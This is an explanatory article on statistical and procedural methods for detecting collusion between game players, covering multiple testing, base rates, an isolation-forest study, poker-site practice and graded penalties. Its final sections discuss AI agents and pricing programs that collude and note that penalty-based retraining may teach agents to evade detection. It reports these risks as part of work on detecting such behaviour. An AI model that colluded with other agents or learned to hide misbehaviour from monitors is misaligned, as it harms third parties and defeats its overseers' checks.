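| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00055 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00055 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00055 | 0.0033 |
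| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.00055 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.00055 | 0.0055 |

Bonferroni flags one pair and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Benjamini–Hochberg's 10% guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to tend to err in the same direction, which is doubtful in a constant-sum game, where one pair's gain is another's loss. A stricter version divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/91 ≈ 5.1. Its guarantee holds however the tests are related, but it would flag only the first pair. The standard version is good enough for choosing which pairs should play more games, but not for accusing anyone.

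### Base rates

A low p-value means innocent players would seldom produce such a result. It doesn't give the probability that this pair is colluding, which also depends on how common collusion is. Suppose, for example, that 500 of 347,890 pairs collude, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
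| Innocent pairs | 3,474 | 343,916 | 347,390 |

Only 450 of the 3,924 flagged pairs are colluding, so the test is right about 11% of the time when it makes an accusation.

A second test with the same error rates, run on new games, would leave 405 colluding pairs and about 35 innocent ones, so about 92% of the remaining pairs would be colluding. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. New games correct for bad luck, but two innocent players with compatible habits will look guilty again.

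Base rates also differ between groups of players. *Apex Legends Anti-cheat Update* (Apexlegends, 2025), a post from the official account of the team battle game Apex Legends, reports that "teaming", or collusion between teams, is concentrated in the higher ranks. If collusion were ten times as common there as in the illustration, a single use of the same test would be right about 57% of the pairs it flagged. This assumes that the test still flags only 1% of innocent pairs, but strong players may look suspicious more often than others.

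### Searching for outliers in a battle game

Greige, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, searched for colluders in an unnamed commercial game. Twenty teams land on a map, collect equipment and fight until one team is left. A shrinking safe area forces the survivors together. Players can't talk to opponents through the game, but videos had shown opposing teams sparing each other and joining forces to finish first and second.

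The main dataset covers 113,060 matches over three days, with 173,603 players and 347,890 pairs of opponents who had met repeatedly. A smaller one covers 44,097 matches over two other days and includes a few colluders whom the designers had already confirmed. The researchers described each pair of opponents by five features:

| Feature | Why it might matter | Figure for opponents in the main dataset |
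|---|---|---|
| Distance between landing points | Allies want to start close together | 31,433 units on average (1,886 for teammates) |
| Difference in final rank | Allies may protect each other until late in the match | 5.19 places on average |
| Acquaintance | The two have also been teammates in at least three matches | 469 pairs |
| Shared matches | The game assigns opponents at random among players of similar skill | 4.6 on average |
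| Consecutive shared matches | The two may have arranged to join at the same time | 22,472 pairs shared three or more in a row |

The designers had identified fewer than 100 colluders, too few to train a classifier. The researchers therefore used an *isolation forest*, which finds unusual cases without labelled examples:

1. Choose a feature at random, such as the difference in rank.
2. Choose a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values, and divide the pairs there.
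3. Keep dividing each group in the same way until every pair is alone.
4. Build many such trees, and average the number of cuts that each pair needed. Unusual pairs need fewer.

Suppose five pairs have average rank differences of 1.2, 5.0, 5.3, 5.6 and 6.0. The first cut can fall anywhere between 1.2 and 6.0, so it has a 3.8/4.8 = 79% chance of isolating the pair at 1.2. The pair at 5.3 always needs at least two cuts.

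The standard score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the pair's average number of cuts and c is the average for the sample size, about 13 for 1,000 pairs. A pair that needs 13 cuts scores 0.50, and one that needs six scores 0.73. Greige and colleagues used 100 trees with samples of 1,000, and a scale on which outliers have negative scores.

The forest flagged 288 pairs in the main dataset and 56 in the smaller one. The designers then reviewed the 20 most abnormal pairs in each. They judged 14 of the 20 in the main dataset to be probable colluders and confirmed 16 of the 20 in the smaller one. Four of the pairs they reviewed show what they were looking for:

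| Dataset and pair | Shared matches | Average places apart | Average landing distance | Designers' finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, A | 11 | 1.18 | 1,971 | Colluding |
| Main, C | 11 | 1.45 | 6,574 | Colluding |
| Main, D | 18 | 3.44 | 18,138 | Not confirmed |
| Smaller, A | 32 | 1.78 | 12,983 | Colluding |

Random selection would hardly ever do this well if colluders are rare. But the designers relied mainly on consecutive matches and repeated close finishes, which the forest had also used, so their agreement with the forest is weaker evidence than a confession or a video would be. The 20 pairs may also represent fewer than 20 separate cases, because two colluding teams produce several pairs of opponents. For example, Pair D and another unconfirmed pair, E, had the same number of matches and the same average rank difference, so they probably came from the same two teams.

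An isolation forest also doesn't distinguish suspicious oddities from harmless ones. In the smaller dataset it flagged pairs who finished more than 14 places apart, although colluders should finish close together. An analyst can discard such cases by checking which feature made each pair unusual.

### Why close finishes are weak evidence

Greige and colleagues also calculated how often two teams would finish next to each other by chance. Twenty places form 190 possible pairs, and nine of these are neighbouring places in the top ten. The chance for one match is therefore 9/190, or 0.047. The chance of exactly three such finishes in five matches is

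10 × 0.047³ × 0.953² = 0.00094.

This assumes that every team is equally likely to finish in any place. If two teams are strong enough to finish in the top ten every time, but in random order within it, the chance in one match rises to 9/45 = 0.2. The chance of three in five is then 0.051, or 54 times as high. For two teams that always finish in the top five, it is 0.23. **Skill alone can therefore turn a one-in-a-thousand coincidence into a common one.**

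The study's data don't fit the random model. If places were random, two teams would finish seven places apart on average, but the actual average was 5.19. Most of these pairs can't have been colluding. The game matches teams by skill, which should reduce the differences between them but doesn't remove them. Two teams that land in the same busy area could also get similar results, because both would be likely to go out early.

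The researchers found 6,771 pairs in the main dataset with a looser version of the pattern, finishing in the top ten and within two places of each other on average. The designers estimated that the game had about 500 colluding players a month. Even if all of them had been active in those three days, each would have needed about 27 partners to account for so many pairs. More likely, the pattern is common among honest players.

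For a better baseline, the investigator could estimate each team's strength from matches without the suspected partner, then simulate the matches the two teams shared. The investigator could also compare the pair with other strong teams that had landed equally close together.

### The pairs nobody checked

The designers' reviews suggest how many of the highest-scoring pairs were colluding, but not how many colluding pairs the forest missed, because nobody checked a sample of the pairs it had not flagged. Greige and colleagues report that the forest found all the confirmed colluders in the smaller dataset. That is encouraging, but there were only a few, and the first cases had come to light through complaints and videos. The forest could miss subtler colluders, who might land far apart or let one team finish lower.

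In the main dataset, the researchers considered only pairs who had met at least five times, apparently about 110,000 pairs. Suppose the designers checked 300 unflagged pairs at random and found no collusion. The 95% upper limit on the rate of collusion would still be about 1%, which allows for 1,100 missed pairs, nearly four times the 288 flagged. Lowering the limit to 288 missed pairs would mean checking about 1,150. A clear case takes the designers around three minutes, so this would take at least 57 hours, and checking all 110,000 would take at least 5,500 hours.

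Analysts can save effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as they weight the results to match the full population. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged pairs mixed together, without their scores. If they also "confirm" collusion in ordinary pairs, their standard of proof is too low.

Three of the study's six researchers worked for EA or its studio Respawn, and EA later automated some of this work in Apex Legends. In February 2025, EA (2025) announced that new detection methods and tougher penalties had led to action against about 1,200 accounts and the removal of 17.4 million ranking points. In September, EA (2025) reported that players' complaints about teaming had fallen by 33% since February. This drop probably means that obvious collusion became less common, but it doesn't measure how many honest players EA punished or how many colluders learned to hide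 better.

Some screens assume that a game contains colluders and only try to identify them. In *Soft Play Detection in Shooter Games Using Hit Matrix Analysis*, Laasonen and Smed (2015) tried to find groups of players who rarely shot each other in a simple game played by eight programs. Two of their methods usually found the colluders when the colluders never shot each other, but failed when they did so half the time. Deciding whether a game contained any colluders was outside the study's scope. They also warn that the method may confuse poor players with colluders, because it doesn't account for skill. An investigator who uses such a screen should also run it on games between innocent players to see how tight a group it finds.

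### How online poker sites handle cases

Poker sites can combine records of play with evidence from outside the game. The Gambling Commission suggests that sites investigate customers' complaints, signs of chip dumping, and players at the same address who share a table. A shared address is a good reason to examine the hands, but housemates may both be playing honestly.

Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, also requires sites to investigate complaints and report any incident they reasonably believe was intentional cheating. Both regulators ask sites to keep the evidence when an investigation leads them to close or disable an account. Sites should keep equally good records of the players they clear, since nobody can estimate a detector's error rate from guilty findings alone.

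People usually make the final decision. *An Inside Look on How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity in Online Poker* describes a team of about 50 analysts, poker experts and former professionals who review alerts and reports in shifts. At least two managers review a case before the site closes an account or confiscates money. RedStar Poker's *Security* page lists random security checks alongside reviews of game logs. A site that recorded the results of its random checks could use them to estimate how much collusion its alerts miss.

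Penalties can include refunds for the victims. Marcus (2010), a blogger on poker cheating, reposted an account of a collusion ring on PokerStars. The site closed 38 accounts and estimated the ring's net profit at $494,000, but paid other players $2.1 million in compensation. The gap may exist because a site can refund players who lost to a ring without charging those who won from it.

In a more recent case, the decisive evidence came from outside the game. Buzzcut, who finished third in an October 2025 tournament on GGPoker, wrote in *GG Millions 10 14 FT Breach* that the winner had shared his screen with others and taken their advice during the final table. GGPoker permanently banned the winner and confiscated about $250,000. One final table contains too few hands to prove this kind of cheating from betting patterns. The case also shows the limits of one site's penalties. In January 2026,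 Card Player reported that WPT Global had hired as an ambassador a professional whom GGPoker had suspended over the affair, and had defended its choice.

An organiser may find it easier to prove that players broke a related rule than that they colluded. Hustler Casino Live, which streams poker played in person, investigated claims that players had gone easy on each other. According to PokerNews' *Hustler Casino Live Clears Britney of Cheating But Hands Out Suspensions* (2026), the show cleared one player of cheating but suspended two for violating its conflict-of-interest policies. Rules that make players disclose their financial ties let an organiser act without proving why somebody folded.

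### A decision procedure

An investigator can move from a long list of scores to a finding in five steps.

1. **Screen every pair.** Use a lenient threshold, and set it using innocent players of similar skill. The result is a list of pairs to test, and nobody should lose an account at this stage.
2. **Replicate on new games.** The highest of 91 independent innocent scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above zero on average, so some suspicious scores should shrink in new games. If five pairs remain, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01 instead of 0.00055. But if the screen and the replication each catch 80% of colluding pairs, together they catch only 64%, so the new match needs to be long enough.
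3. **Rule out self-interest.** Check whether the players gave up any of their own payoff, using only what they knew at the time. Include the value of later favours and finishing places. A favour that cost nothing can still count, but only if it depends on who receives it.
4. **Swap identities.** Change the seats, replace the partner with a player of similar skill and style, and give false labels to agents that can read them. If the players are people, look for natural swaps in their records. Treat the case as unresolved if there are none.
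5. **Review by hand.** Ask at least two experts to judge the games separately, without knowing the scores. They should look for innocent explanations and count failed favours as well as successful ones. Accused people should see the main evidence and have a chance to answer it.

Reaching a verdict can take months. Riot Games' *Seungmin "ban" Oh* describes a match-fixing case in which the publisher learned of screenshots in August 2025 but never conclusively verified them. An outside firm finished interviewing witnesses in November. In December, Riot opened disciplinary proceedings based on testimony and documents, and let the player submit a statement.

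### Choosing the right label

The steps can support different conclusions, depending on who helped or harmed whom.

| What the investigator has found | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| A high score in one set of games | None yet; play more games |
| Favouritism that follows a seat, or moves that served the player's own interest | Habit or ordinary play |
| Arnold harms Charles more than the position explains, in new games and from different seats, but treats similar players normally | Arnold is *targeting* Charles |
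| Arnold repeatedly favours Brenda over similar players, but she doesn't favour him | One-sided favouritism |
| Arnold and Brenda each favour the other over similar players, in new games and from different seats, and Charles loses by it | An *implicit alliance* |
| The same pattern, plus messages arranging it, a secret code or a payment tied to the favours | An *agreement* |

The label "implicit alliance" should mean the investigator looked for an agreement and didn't find one. If the record omits private messages, the report should say the players may have had an agreement. Messages alone don't establish collusion, since players may make a deal and then ignore it.

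An investigator who discovers a payment outside the game may conclude that one-sided favouritism was part of an agreement. The investigator may also find that one person controls both accounts, which breaks most sites' rules even though only one player is involved.

Replay Poker, an online poker site, treats collusion as a range of offences, from soft play (players going easy on each other) and implicit collusion to outright cheating. It considers collusion malicious when players have a secret arrangement and intend to profit from others. A site with such rules can penalise soft play without claiming to have proved a secret arrangement.

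### Banning a person or retraining a program

The evidence required should depend on the harm that a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a pair is colluding, B the harm that acting prevents if they are, and F the harm it does if they aren't. Acting is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)F, or

p > F/(B + F).

These values of F/B are only illustrations:

| Action | F/B | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
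| Seat the pair at separate tables | 0.05 | 5% |
| Retrain a program | 0.5 | 33% |
| Permanently ban a person | 50 | 98% |

In the base-rate example, the 11% probability after one test would justify only putting the suspected players at separate tables. The 92% probability after two tests would justify retraining a program but not banning a person, because a banned player may lose money, reputation and an account built up over years. Greige and colleagues accept that it is better to miss some cheats than to ban an honest player.

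A program's owner can also act without deciding whether two copies are allies. If their shared habits harm a third player, retraining may be sensible even when the accurate finding is only that the habits are compatible. A human player, however, should not be banned because their style happens to suit another player's.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes penalties that become harsher after repeated violations or as the evidence gets stronger. An agent might first lose points or a communication channel, then access to valuable interactions, and finally its place in the system. The paper cites simulations in which raising a penalty for above-average prices brought collusion between pricing programs close to zero. However, it warns that retraining agents with penalties may teach them to evade detection, or make them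 so cautious that they stop cooperating in legitimate ways.

The owner should therefore keep at least one test out of the retraining process. If the program learns to lower its collusion-table score, for example, a new partner swap can show whether it still favours its old ally. The owner should also check that the program still plays well against strangers, since avoiding every move that helps a rival means missing many good moves.

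Bans are harder to enforce on programs than on people. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it under a new name. An organiser can make this workaround less useful by extending the ban to the developer's other entries until those entries pass the same tests.
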